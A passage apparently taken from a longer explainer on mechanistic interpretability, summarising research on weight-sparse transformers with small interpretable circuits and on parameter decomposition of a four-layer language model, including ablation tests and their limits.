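In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. A node in their circuits is a single neuron or channel (one coordinate of a vector inside the model), and an edge is a single nonzero weight.

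For each of 20 simple tasks, they then found the smallest circuit that could do the task while every other node was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Ablating the smaller circuits severely reduced performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP block has one neuron that detects either kind of mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the string. The circuit therefore explains both where the head attends and what it outputs.

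Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the text to track how deeply the brackets are nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction is stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because the researchers hadn't used such inputs to find the circuit.

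Circuits can still share parts when weights are sparse. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The others could serve different circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights are individually interpretable, far more than in ordinary models, but that one weight can take part in many circuits.

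The main drawback is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. To partly address this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This shows that the signal corresponds to something the ordinary model uses, but not that the two models have the same circuit.

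### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into components without changing the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on any one input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a new version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as

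*W* = Σ꜀ *U꜀V꜀ᵀ* + Δ

where each term *U꜀V꜀ᵀ* reads one direction, *V꜀*, and writes another, *U꜀*, and Δ is a small remainder. The model ended up with about 10,000 such parts in use, of which around 205 mattered at a typical token position. Parts of the attention layers usually spanned several heads. A head can therefore be too small a unit as well as too large, because one computation may be divided among several heads.

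Bushnaq and colleagues treat parts as unimportant only if the output stays the same under every combination of ablations to them. This test is especially relevant to opposing mechanisms. Suppose that part A adds 2 to a logit and part B subtracts 2. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so a circuit without either part could be perfectly faithful. But ablating only one changes the logit by 2, so the test counts both as important. To enforce this requirement, they search for the combinations of ablations that damage the output most and train the decomposition to withstand them.

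This rule fits the inclusive reading because it keeps mechanisms whose effects cancel. It would also have avoided a problem in automated circuit discovery, where searching for a high lead always removes the opposing head.

The decomposition is far from complete. With only the important parts active, the model predicted text about as well as the original model had after 8–12% of its training. Damaging ablations found by longer searches also changed the output drastically. The KL divergence was 0.8 after 20 search steps but 25 after 160. The researchers don't think complete resistance to such searches would be desirable, but they saw signs that some parts were involved in two unrelated computations.

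Mechanisms that are always active together may be particularly hard to separate. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* was unsure whether the method could yet separate two circuits that are active almost all the time, though it should be able to in theory. Copying and recall should be easier to separate because many prompts involve only one of them, which favors assigning them different parts during training. Researchers could then ablate each set of parts on the iPhone prompt and check whether the logit of the other mechanism's answer changes.
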